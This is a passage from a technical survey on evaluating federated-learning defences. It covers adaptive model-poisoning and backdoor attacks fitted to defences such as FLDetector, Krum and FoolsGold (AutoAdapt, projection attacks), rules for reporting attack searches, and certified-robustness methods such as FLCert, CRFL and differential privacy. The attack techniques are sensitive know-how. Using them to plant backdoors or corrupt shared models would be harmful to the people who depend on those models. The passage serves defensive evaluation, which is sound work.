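| FEMNIST | 7.2 | 29.7 | 24.3 |

The Fang attack does badly here, even though its inventors proved that it is the best choice for a single round by their own measure of damage. A likely reason on CIFAR-10 is that Dyn-Opt's best direction is the negative of each coordinate's standard deviation. This direction is negative in every coordinate and every round, so its effects add up over time, much like those of PoisonedFL.

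The *ByzFL* testing library offers two searches of this kind, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM. Each round, they try a preset list of strengths for the ALIE and IPM formulas, respectively, and keep the strength that moves the server's output furthest from the honest mean. This improves on a fixed formula with little extra computation, but it still searches over only one number in one round. In an example by González and colleagues, with ten honest clients and two malicious ones, the trimmed mean did well under Opt-ALIE but worse under two other attacks.

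### Using the defence's own test against it

An evaluator can sometimes find the most damaging attack by studying the rule a defence uses to accept or reject updates. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence that computes the aggregate with and without each client's update and discards the updates that seem to harm the model most. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr noticed that if the aggregation rule used for this comparison already removes extreme values, a gigantic update barely changes the aggregate. The malicious update then gets about the same score as an honest one, and some of the gigantic updates are included in the final average. On MNIST, the gigantic updates lowered this defence's accuracy by 84.2 points, compared with 0.3 for the Fang attack, and an evaluator who assumed that attacks must be subtle would have missed this weakness.

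FLDetector is a more recent case. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the change in the global model:

$$\hat\Delta_t=\Delta_{t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1}),$$

where $H$ is an estimate of how gradients change as the parameters change. It then measures the distance between the predicted and actual updates, and removes the group of clients with the largest distances over recent rounds. In tests by Khan and colleagues, FLDetector caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging a single honest client, even when they added noise to the pictures or labels.

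Khan and colleagues then fitted an attack to the detector. Each malicious client computes the server's prediction and sends it with a small harmful addition, whose length equals the average prediction error across clients. The malicious clients therefore look about as predictable as everyone else. These are the results with 20% malicious clients:

| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients flagged, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients flagged, FedAvg |
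|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On MNIST with FedSGD, the server would have removed about 36 of the 80 honest clients and kept all 20 attackers. On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed every attacker even before anyone fitted the attack to it. Khan and colleagues suggest that honest updates on FEMNIST vary so much that malicious ones blend in anyway.

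At smaller shares of malicious clients, the detector still caught all the attackers in two settings, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, although it also flagged 21% and 37% of the honest clients. The results for this attack are detection rates, which show that it gets past the detector but don't measure how far it lowers accuracy. A formula sets the length of the harmful addition, so the attack isn't a full search. A tester could probably do more damage by varying that length and checking the model's accuracy.

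### Meeting several constraints at once

Many papers on defences already include an "adaptive" attack, but the word can mean very little. In 2024, Krauß, König and colleagues, in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, criticised the most common version. In that version, which comes from early work on backdoors, a malicious client trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

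$$\mathrm{Loss}=\alpha\,\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{stealth}} .$$

The first term rewards a working backdoor and high accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the second rewards looking normal to the defence. The evaluator fixes $\alpha$ in advance, and a poor choice can make the defence look more robust than it is.

Suppose the attack works best when some quantity $x$ equals 3, but the defence rejects anything above 1. The weighted sum of losses $\alpha(x-3)^2+(1-\alpha)(x-1)^2$ is smallest at $x=1+2\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.3$ that is 1.6, which the defence rejects. A smaller $\alpha$ brings $x$ closer to 1, but $x$ stays above 1 for any positive $\alpha$. With several constraints, training may also do little to satisfy those whose violations are numerically small.

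Krauß and colleagues' method, AutoAdapt, adjusts the pressure during training instead. The attacker first trains honest models on the malicious clients' data and records the lowest and highest value of each measurement that the defence uses. These become the limits for the poisoned model. Each limit has its own multiplier $\mu_j$, and the client minimises

$$\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{attack}}+\frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j\Big(\max(0,\mu_j+\rho h_j)^2-\mu_j^2\Big),$$

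where $\rho$ is a positive constant. After each step, $\mu_j$ increases by $\rho h_j$ if the model still violates limit $j$ and returns to zero if it doesn't. In the example above with $\rho=2$, successive solutions are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, so the excess halves every time.

The main tests used 20 clients with similar data, nine of them malicious, and a backdoor that makes the model label green cars as birds. In the hardest case, the attacker had to keep two distance measures within the honest range in each of seven layers, which makes 28 constraints. AutoAdapt met 26 of them and missed the other two by a tiny amount. In the layer-by-layer tests, the weighted sum left at least one layer outside the range, even after Krauß and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$.

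They also report that AutoAdapt is 15 times faster than the old method. Nine runs of the old method took 229 seconds, while AutoAdapt took 15 seconds when the constraints applied only in the last of ten training passes. In their default set-up, which applies the constraints in the last three passes, AutoAdapt took 20.5 seconds, so it was 11 times faster.

The adapted backdoor got past a clustering filter, FoolsGold, Krum and Multi-Krum, and it then worked every time in the clustering and Krum tests. However, the Krum tests had nine malicious clients out of 20, which narrowly violates Krum's condition $2f+2<n$. AutoAdapt also needs a version of the defence's test that can serve as a training loss, and Krauß and colleagues admit that this can be very hard to construct.

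### Searching inside what the rule accepts

An attacker can also satisfy a constraint by taking a harmful training step and then moving the result back to the nearest acceptable point. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to federations in which each client adds random noise to its update to protect its data. The malicious clients train to increase the loss. Against the trimmed mean, they limit each coordinate of their updates to the range of honest values that remains after trimming. Against Multi-Krum, they keep their updates as close to the centre of the honest updates as the closest honest update is.

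With 3 of 20 clients malicious, the fitted attack raised the error under Multi-Krum above 60% in two of the three training protocols tested. An unfitted version raised that error on Fashion-MNIST from 22% to only 31% in one of these protocols and 23% in the other. Under the trimmed mean, the fitted attack raised the error on MNIST to as much as 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. In several settings, the damage rose sharply as the share of malicious clients went from 10% to 15%, so an evaluator who tested only 10% could easily have missed the increase.

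The attacker in these tests sees every honest client's noisy update, which is a strong assumption. Under the third protocol, which allows each parameter only two values, Multi-Krum remained effective on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST until 20 to 25% of clients were malicious.

### Planning over many rounds

All of these searches look for the best update for the current round, so they can miss attacks that work across several rounds, such as PoisonedFL, from *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*.

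Reinforcement learning can in principle search for attacks that span a whole training run. The attacker simulates the federation and trains a policy, a function that takes the current global model and returns a malicious update. The policy is rewarded for the damage at the end of the run, so it can learn to do less harm in one round to do more later. In practice, the policy has to choose a few attack settings rather than each of the update's millions of coordinates. A learned attack may fail because the defence is good, but it may also fail because the simulation was unrealistic or the policy was trained too briefly.

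Meta-Stackelberg training uses the same idea to build a defence. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here the server commits first. It trains a defence policy in simulation against several types of attacker, then adapts the policy to the attacks it meets. An evaluator should test such a defence on types of attack it was not trained on, because good results on familiar types are weak evidence of how it will perform against new ones.

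*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) lets both the server and the attacker adapt during training. The server adjusts how much weight each client gets. The attacker picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 each round, and every malicious client sends $(1-2a)$ times its honest gradient. The attacker tries to increase the model's loss while keeping the server's trust. With ten clients and 50 rounds on MNIST, StratFL kept accuracy above 99% even when seven of the ten clients were malicious.

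The attacker is much weaker than this description suggests. The most harmful choice, $a=1$, is sign flipping at ordinary strength. If 40% of clients do this, the average update shrinks to a fifth of its honest size but still points in the right direction. Every method compared, including plain averaging, kept about 99% accuracy on MNIST with up to 40% malicious clients, so the test can't distinguish between defences in that range. The attacker also starts at $a=0.5$, which means sending no change at all, and adjusts $a$ by a hundredth of the gradient each round. It could reach $a=1$ within 50 rounds only if that gradient averaged about 1, so $a$ may have stayed near 0.5.

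Anyone who reimplements StratFL should also check the sign in the server's formula, which, as printed, makes a client look more suspicious when its model does well. The server also needs 1,000 clean labelled images, although the paper calls FLTrust's use of clean data unreasonable for most deployments.

### Signs of a weak search

A search that finds a stronger attack tightens the upper bound $R(T)$ from the fixed attacks. It can't show that no stronger attack exists unless someone also proves that the search covers every possibility, as in the trimmed-mean example. Yue and colleagues found with Trapsetter that a stronger attack was still possible after years of work on optimised attacks.

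However, an evaluator can often tell that a search has failed. One sign is that a simpler attack does more damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested 35 combinations of rule, dataset and model in which the attacker saw all honest updates. In six of them, an attack that ignored the server's rule did more damage than the one fitted to it. The difference was 5.4 points for the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and less than 2 points in the other five. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, purely random values reduced accuracy to 12.7%, while the fitted attack reduced it only to 17.3%.

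More knowledge should not make an attacker weaker either, because the attacker can ignore it. But on the Purchase data under the trimmed mean, Min-Max lowered accuracy by 16.9 points when the attacker saw all honest updates and by 26.8 points when they didn't. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute a smaller discrepancy of this kind to chance differences between runs, and each of their figures is an average of only three runs. Whatever the cause, the better-informed attacker could have lowered accuracy by more than 16.9 points.

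The same reasoning applies to the number of malicious clients. An attacker with eight clients can let three of them behave honestly, so it should do at least as much harm as an attacker with five. If accuracy rises as the attacker gains clients, and the rise is too large to be chance, the search has missed a stronger attack. If accuracy stays level, the defence may be filtering out every attack, but the search is still worth checking. The server's settings must stay the same for this comparison, because a trimmed mean that removes more values when there are more malicious clients becomes a different defence each time their number changes.

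Large differences between random seeds or starting points are another warning. They may reflect ordinary variation in training, or the search may be getting stuck, as it did in the Krum example. To tell these apart, the evaluator can take the best attack found from any start and rerun it with all the seeds. If it does well with all of them, the other searches had got stuck.

It also helps to test the search on a defence with a known weakness. A search that can't break the plain mean, or can't rediscover a published attack on Krum, provides no evidence about a new defence.

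### When to stop, and what to report

There is no natural end to a search, so the evaluator needs a rule, preferably one chosen before seeing any results. The following is a reasonable one:

1. Run the fixed attacks first. The search has to do at least as much damage as the best of them.
2. Search with a small budget of complete training runs, such as 20, from several starting points.
3. Keep doubling the total number of runs. Stop when two doublings in a row have each lowered the worst accuracy by less than a chosen margin, such as one point, and none of the warning signs remain.
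4. Rerun the most damaging attack with new random seeds and report that accuracy.

Suppose the worst accuracy is 71% after 20 runs, 64% after 40, 63.5% after 80 and 63.2% after 160, and the evaluator stops there. If the new seeds give an average of 64.1%, the evaluator should report that figure. The margin should be larger than the chance variation in accuracy, so each candidate may need several seeds, and those runs count towards the budget.

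The rule only implies that more of the same search is unlikely to find a stronger attack. Before PoisonedFL broke Multi-Krum on MNIST, the search for attacks on that defence would have seemed complete. The evaluator should therefore use part of the budget for a different kind of search, such as one for attacks whose updates keep a fixed direction across rounds.

Readers can't interpret a failed search without knowing how hard the evaluator tried. A report should state what the attacker knew, which quantities the search varied and over what range, how many complete training runs it used, and how the lowest accuracy found fell as the number of runs grew. A hundred runs that vary only the strength of sign flipping are much weaker evidence for a defence than a hundred that also vary the attack's direction and timing.

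The paper should also report how often the server sampled the malicious clients. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had the server sample 10 of 50 clients per round instead of all 50, the damage from Dyn-Opt under the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.8 points to 14.0. If the paper compares defences, each one needs its own search with the same budget, because an attack fitted to one defence will usually make the others look better than they are. Publishing the code and the best attack found lets the next evaluator build on them.

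## Certificates against malicious clients during training

The most direct way to prove a certificate for training is to bound the attacker's influence in a single round and follow the error through later rounds. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and shows how quickly such a bound becomes useless.

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the poisoned and the clean model after round $t$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their parameters. Suppose the model has $d$ parameters, the learning rate is $\lambda$, and malicious clients can add at most $b$ to the aggregated gradient. If moving the model by a distance $e$ changes each coordinate of the honest gradient by at most $ce$, then

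$$e_{t+1}\le(1+\lambda dc)\,e_t+\lambda b .$$

Panda and colleagues show that $c=\tfrac14$ for a simple one-layer network. With 7,850 parameters, enough to classify MNIST digits, and $\lambda=0.01$, the bound can grow about 20-fold per round, or by a factor of $10^{1314}$ over 1,000 rounds. In each round, their defence changes only the $k$ parameters for which the aggregated update is largest in size. For $k=100$, this reduces the growth to 1.5-fold per round, but that still comes to $10^{176}$. (The closed formula they print grows more slowly, but it can be too low for learning rates below 1. With $dc=10$, $\lambda=0.1$ and ten rounds it gives $11b$, while the true distance can reach $102b$.)

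The bound is weak because it assumes that every small error grows as fast as possible in every round. Training many separate models and having them vote avoids this problem, because the attacker does not affect most of them.

### Voting over disjoint groups

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the clients into disjoint groups, trains a separate model in each group and has the models vote on every input. A malicious client can send any update in any round, but it affects only its own group's model. At worst, it switches that model's vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by two votes.

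Suppose there are 100 groups, and 70 models vote "cat", 20 vote "dog" and the other ten vote for something else. If 24 malicious clients each spoil a different group, "cat" still wins by 46 votes to 44. A 25th could produce a tie, which FLCert settles in favour of the label with the lower number. In general, if the top two labels have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, the answer survives any $m$ malicious clients as long as

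$$2m<n_1-n_2 .$$

The certificate holds whether or not an attack has already happened. If the vote is 70 to 20, replacing the updates of any 24 clients with honest ones would not have changed the answer.

In the main MNIST test, 1,000 clients formed 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy was 81%, apparently for clients with similar data, and at most 74% when their data differed. A picture counts towards these figures only if its correct label leads by about 200 votes out of 500. These accuracies are good given that each group had only two clients on average, and so about 120 training pictures. A single model trained with plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

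Splitting clients into more, smaller groups can tolerate more malicious clients, but each model then learns from less data, so accuracy falls when there is no attack. FLCert was less accurate than a single shared model when no client was malicious.

The proof needs no assumption about the model or the attack. Cao and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the bound without assuming something about how the groups train. But it does need three things from the server:

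- Clients must not be able to choose or change their group. FLCert assigns them by hashing a permanent user ID. A hash fills groups unevenly, and with 1,000 clients and 500 groups, about 68 groups would be empty by chance, so an implementation needs a rule for them.
- Each client must stay in its group throughout training. This is difficult in cross-device federations without stable identities. If an attacker can rejoin under new IDs, each one counts as another malicious client.
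- The server must fix the random seeds, so that a group of honest clients produces the same model whether or not other groups are under attack.

Clients don't have to do more work, because models for small groups converge faster. After 100 rounds, certified accuracy was already 73%, compared with 74% after much longer training. Cao and colleagues calculate that these 100 rounds require as much computation from each client as training one shared model for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each round. The extra work comes at prediction time, when the operator has to store and run 500 models. That may be practical on a server but hardly on a phone.

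The same vote count protects against backdoors, because a picture with a trigger is just another input. Certified accuracy was similar on pictures with and without triggers, since a small patch rarely fools a clean model. A trigger that does fool clean models, like the alterations in the IBA attack, would still work, because the vote would be wrong even without the malicious clients.

Differences between clients' data are a particular problem for small groups, because a group may have few examples of some classes. *CARVY-FL* (August 2026) addresses this with anticlustering, which puts dissimilar clients together so that the groups resemble each other. It reports higher certified accuracy and a lower attack success rate than FLCert. An evaluator should check how the server decides which clients are dissimilar. If the server relies on information from the clients, a malicious client could influence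 which groups honest clients join and so affect more than one group.

### Voting over random subsets

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, had earlier used random subsets, which can overlap. Each model trains on $k$ clients drawn at random from all $n$. If $m$ clients are malicious, the chance that a subset contains at least one of them is

$$q=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

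Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of all possible subsets whose models vote for the top two labels when no client is malicious. At worst, every affected model switches from the first label to the second, so the answer is safe if

$$p_1-p_2>2q .$$

With 1,000 clients, subsets of ten and 20 malicious clients, a subset is clean with probability

$$\frac{980}{1000}\times\frac{979}{999}\times\dots\times\frac{971}{991}\approx0.816 .$$

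So $q\approx0.184$, and the winning label must lead by more than 0.37. If only two labels received votes, the winning label would need just over 68% of them.

There are about $10^{23}$ possible subsets, so Cao and colleagues train 500 models and use their votes to estimate a lower bound on $p_1$. They choose the confidence level so that the chance of a wrong certificate for any of the 10,000 test pictures is at most 0.1%. This cautious estimate raises the number of votes the correct label needs to about 395 of the 500, or 79%, when 20 clients are malicious.

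They report a certified accuracy of 88% for this case, meaning that 88% of the test pictures passed that threshold. That is plausible, since each model learned an easy task from about 600 pictures. The exact figure depends on how the models voted, but the formula alone is enough to check another of their results, that certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 malicious clients. Even if all 500 models agree, the estimate only shows that $p_1$ is at least 96.8%, which is enough to certify 60 malicious clients but not 61.

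The estimate can fail if there are too few models. The FLCert paper tested random subsets on activity data from 30 phone users with 15 models, and could not certify any input against even one malicious client. Even when all 15 models agree, $p_1$ is only guaranteed to be at least 37% at the required confidence level. In the 2021 tests on the same data, the server trained a model for each of the 435 possible pairs of users, so it needed no estimate. A unanimous prediction could then be certified against eight malicious users.

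### How voting scales

The size of the groups limits the share of malicious clients that voting can tolerate. These are the limits for a unanimous vote, assuming a large federation and, for random subsets, enough models to make the estimation error negligible:

| Clients per model | Disjoint groups | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 10 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.069% |

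Random subsets have a slightly higher limit because several malicious clients sometimes land in the same subset, where one would have been enough to spoil that subset's model. With a realistic number of models, disjoint subsets are better when few clients are malicious, because that method counts votes exactly.

Panda and colleagues argue that voting can't provide any guarantee in a cross-device federation if more than 0.5% of clients are malicious. They assume that there are at least 10,000 clients and that the server trains each model on a subset of 1% of them, or at least 100 clients. The server can choose smaller subsets, although this lowers accuracy, so the 0.5% limit doesn't apply to voting in general.

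For disjoint groups, the number of models matters more, because there must be more than twice as many models as malicious clients. Suppose 100 of a federation's million phones (0.01%) are malicious. With 500 groups, the correct label needs the same 200-vote lead as in the MNIST test, but each model learns from 2,000 phones instead of two, so voting could work well. If the same share of a billion phones were malicious, there would be 100,000 malicious phones, and the operator would need over 200,000 models.

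Twenty hospitals could form five groups of four. A unanimous vote would withstand two malicious hospitals, and a vote of four to one would withstand one. But each hospital would lose most of the benefit of sharing data, because each model would learn from only four hospitals.

### Clipping and smoothing the parameters

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies a single model instead. Its first author is not the Xie of *Fall of Empires*. In each round, the server averages the updates and shrinks the model's parameter vector to length $\rho$ if it is longer. In every round but the last, it then adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and takes a vote among their predictions for each input.

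The certificate is a radius for each test input. If the attacker changed each poisoned training example by less than this radius, the vote has the same winner as it would have had without the attack. The radius does not bound changes to the test input or the number of malicious clients, which the server has to assume in advance.

The proof has three steps. Suppose $R$ malicious clients attack together in one round. Each has weight $p$ in the average. It trains for $\tau$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, with a share $s$ of each batch poisoned, and then multiplies its update by $\gamma$. Let $a=p\gamma\tau\eta s$, and let $\delta$ be the change to each poisoned example.

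1. The attack moves the average model by at most $2RaL\lVert\delta\rVert$, where $L$ bounds how fast the training gradient changes as the data change.
2. The noise makes the poisoned and clean models hard to tell apart. If their parameters differ by a distance $D$ before the noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two noisy models (a measure of how different two distributions are) is $D^2/2\sigma^2$. Each later round of honest training multiplies the bound by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$, which is less than 1.
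3. If the top two labels win shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the noisy copies, the winner can't change while the divergence is at most $-\log\big(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\big)$.

If there are $K$ later rounds, these steps give

$$\mathrm{radius}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2\,RaL}\sqrt{\frac{-\log\big(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\big)}{\big(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1\big)^K}} .$$

Twice as many malicious clients halve the radius, as does twice as much scaling.

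The radius can be small under CRFL's default settings, which the FLCert paper gives as $\rho=15$ and $\sigma=0.01$. For logistic regression (a one-layer classifier), Xie and colleagues prove that $L=\sqrt{2+2\rho+\rho^2}$, which is about 16 here. Suppose one of 100 equally weighted clients is malicious, takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and poisons half of each batch. If all 1,000 noisy copies agree on an input, the radius is about 0.77. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the certificate then doesn't cover changing even one pixel from black to white. If the attacker also scales the update by 100 to replace the whole model, the radius falls to 0.008.

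In theory, the radius grows without limit as honest clients keep training. It didn't in the experiments, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical issues. But at the settings above, $\rho/\sigma$ is 1,500, so each honest round multiplies the bound by a number that differs from 1 only after more than 488,000 decimal places. Further training would therefore make no practical difference even with perfect arithmetic. A much smaller ratio would help the certificate, but it would require so much noise that the model would probably be useless.

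The assumptions are also restrictive. The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression on loan records, MNIST and EMNIST. The certificate assumes that malicious clients attack in only one round, although the paper sketches an extension to repeated attacks. It also assumes that they train on their poisoned data and then scale the resulting update, so it doesn't cover a client that sends an arbitrary update. The value of $L$ in the experiments applies to altered pictures with unchanged labels, but a typical backdoor depends on false labels.

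The FLCert paper lists CRFL's certified accuracy as zero with a single malicious client. CRFL's own results assume a narrower threat model, so the two papers are consistent. CRFL certifies against data changes within a finite radius, which cannot cover a client that may change its data by any amount.

CRFL needs only one training run, but its noise can greatly reduce accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that the model lost nearly half its ordinary accuracy when the noise was high enough to stop the F3BA backdoor attack in most rounds.

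### Differential privacy

Some federations already add noise to protect clients' privacy, and the same noise can limit poisoning. Training is differentially private at the level of clients if adding, removing or replacing one client hardly changes the probability of any outcome. Let $M(D)$ be the randomly trained model, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the data of two federations that differ in one client. For every set $E$ of possible models,

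$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures.

Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turn this into a certificate. Take $\delta=0$ first. If $k$ clients change, applying the inequality $k$ times gives a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's average confidence in the top two labels for some input, where the average is over the randomness of training. After an attack by $k$ clients, the first is at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1$ and the second at most $e^{k\varepsilon}p_2$. The top label is safe if $e^{-k\varepsilon}p_1>e^{k\varepsilon}p_2$, which means

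$$k<\frac{\log(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $p_1=0.9$, $p_2=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the right-hand side is 2.89, so the prediction withstands two malicious clients.

Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 would raise the number of malicious clients the prediction can withstand to 14 if the model stayed as confident. But a lower $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which makes the model less confident. If the confidences became 0.45 and 0.35, the prediction would withstand only one malicious client. The best $\varepsilon$ is therefore an intermediate value that depends on the task.

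In their main tests, Xie and colleagues trained a model across 200 clients on an easy task, distinguishing zeros from ones in MNIST. The certificate covered the most malicious clients, about four, at $\varepsilon\approx0.63$, where the model was 97% accurate without an attack. For distinguishing aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15. The certificate covered fewer malicious clients when clients' data differed more.

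The limit of four comes largely from $\delta$, which they set to 0.0029. Their full formula is

$$k<\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\log\frac{p_1(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}{p_2(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}.$$

Even with perfect confidence ($p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$), the right-hand side is only 4.5 at $\varepsilon=0.63$.

These figures understate how many malicious clients the same models can provably tolerate, because the proof bounds the two confidences separately. With only two classes, the prediction is safe as long as the attacker can't raise $p_2$ to one half. Applying the privacy inequality to $p_2$ alone increases the limit for a perfectly confident model from four clients to seven. A similar argument raises the number in the first example from two to three.

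The proof requires the server to clip the updates and add the noise. The server shrinks any update longer than a fixed maximum to that length, adds the updates together, adds noise to the sum and then averages. Malicious clients can send any update, because the server will clip it. If clients clipped their own updates and added the noise themselves, malicious ones could skip both steps, and the guarantee would fail.

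In a second version of the certificate, clients add the noise during their own training. The guarantee holds up to a set number of poisoned examples, rather than a set number of malicious clients. It also requires malicious clients to run the training program correctly, so it covers data poisoning but not model poisoning.

The certificate applies to average confidence over many possible training runs, not to a particular model. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate this average. An operator who deploys just one model gets a weaker guarantee, which limits how much malicious clients can raise the probability of an error. If a training run has a 10% chance of producing a model that misclassifies an input, two malicious clients can raise that chance to at most 27% at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0$. Releasing all 1,000 models would give the full certificate but weaken the clients'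 privacy, because every model reveals a little more about their data.

Xie and colleagues also bound the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. For a backdoor, this is the model's loss on inputs with the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. With $\delta=0$, $k$ malicious clients can't reduce the average loss below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value in a clean model. If the clean value is 2 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, two clients can't reduce it below 0.74, but the bound for ten clients is 0.013, which rules out very little. If the clean value stays the same, this bound always improves as $\varepsilon$ falls, unlike the certificate for predictions.

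### Guarantees for aggregation rules

Theorems about robust aggregation rules cover arbitrary malicious updates, apply to neural networks and need only one model. But they bound an error in the gradient, which is only loosely related to the model's accuracy.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define what makes a rule robust. Let $n$ clients send updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$, at most $f$ of them malicious, and let $\bar x_S$ be the average over a set $S$ of clients. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every possible choice of updates and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

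$$\lVert\mathrm{output}-\bar x_S\rVert^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2 .$$

The squared error must always be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest clients' updates, whichever $n-f$ clients are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues' condition is similar but only has to hold on average.

No rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. For example, suppose 16 of 20 clients send 0, the other four send 1, and any four clients may be malicious. If the malicious clients are the ones sending 1, all the honest clients agree and their variance is zero, so the rule has to return 0. But the malicious clients could instead be four of those sending 0, in which case the honest average is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The rule receives the same values in both cases, so it still returns 0. Its squared error is then 0.0625, a third of the variance, which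 equals $f/(n-2f)=4/12$.

Ignoring constant factors, Allouah and colleagues find that $\kappa$ is 0.44 for the trimmed mean in this case, 1.33 for Krum and 1.78 for the median. With very few malicious clients, $\kappa$ approaches zero for the trimmed mean but stays near 1 for Krum and the median. Nearest neighbour mixing, which first replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, can bring $\kappa$ for Krum and the median close to the best possible value.

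Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show what this means for a whole training run. Let $\mathcal L$ be the average loss of the honest clients and $\mathcal L_i$ the loss of client $i$. They measure how much honest clients differ with two constants, $G$ and $B$, chosen so that at every $w$

$$\frac1{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_i(w)-\nabla\mathcal L(w)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(w)\rVert^2,$$

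where $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients. If $\kappa B^2<1$ and $\beta$ bounds how fast the gradient of $\mathcal L$ changes, then after $T$ rounds at learning rate $1/\beta$

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L(w_t)\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}+\frac{2\beta\,(\mathcal L(w_0)-\min\mathcal L)}{(1-\kappa B^2)\,T}.$$

The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first doesn't. Some such error is unavoidable, because no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than

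$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

This is because, as in the example with 20 clients, a few clients whose data favour a different model may be honest or malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of them.

The denominator also gives a breakdown point. If the malicious share $f/n$ is $1/(2+B^2)$ or more, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error. This threshold is 50% when $B=0$ and 25% when $B^2=2$. With 20 clients and $B^2=2$, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below $G^2/64$ if one client is malicious, or below $G^2/4$ if four are. With five malicious clients, no limit can be guaranteed.

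Allouah and colleagues saw a similar breakdown on MNIST. They gave each of ten honest clients pictures of a single class and added between one and nine malicious clients that flipped the signs of their gradients. All four rules they tried, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, even with nearest neighbour mixing. An evaluator can't rely on the usual 50% limit when clients' data differ this much.

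### Why a small gradient does not certify a prediction

A small gradient means that a small change to the model would hardly affect the honest clients' average loss. That loss may still be high, because a neural network can have many points where the gradient is small and accuracy is poor. The theorem also bounds an average over all rounds, so it doesn't show that the last model has a small gradient. It assumes that every honest client sends one exact gradient per round, whereas FedAvg samples clients and has them take many steps.

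For some simpler models, including many convex ones, Allouah and colleagues can bound the loss itself, which also limits the number of errors a classifier makes. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$ on every misclassified example, so an average loss of 0.2 means that the model misclassifies at most 29% of the honest clients' training examples. But a limit on total errors doesn't show that any particular input is safe. Calculating the bound also requires constants such as $G$, which depend on data the server can't see. Even in a least-squares test where Allouah and colleagues could compute these constants, the bound exceeded the model's initial loss when more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

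A low loss on honest data also doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose a model's prediction depends on $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every honest example. The loss on honest data then doesn't depend on $w_2$, so an attacker can make $w_2$ large without changing that loss or its gradient. This gives the attacker control over the prediction for any input with $x_2=1$.

The median would block this attack, because every honest client sends zero for $w_2$. But $(f,\kappa)$-robustness alone doesn't rule out the attack, since the definition allows an error in $w_2$ whenever honest clients disagree about $w_1$. If that error moves $w_2$ by 0.01 per round, $w_2$ can reach 5 after 500 rounds, because no honest client sends an update that would reverse the change.

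## Altered inputs after training, and the CLEVER score

Guarantees about training don't protect the finished model from altered inputs. Even a model trained only by honest clients can fail when someone changes a few pixels, so an evaluator has to test for evasion separately. CLEVER, the score FederatedTrust uses for certified robustness, concerns evasion.

### Attacking a finished model

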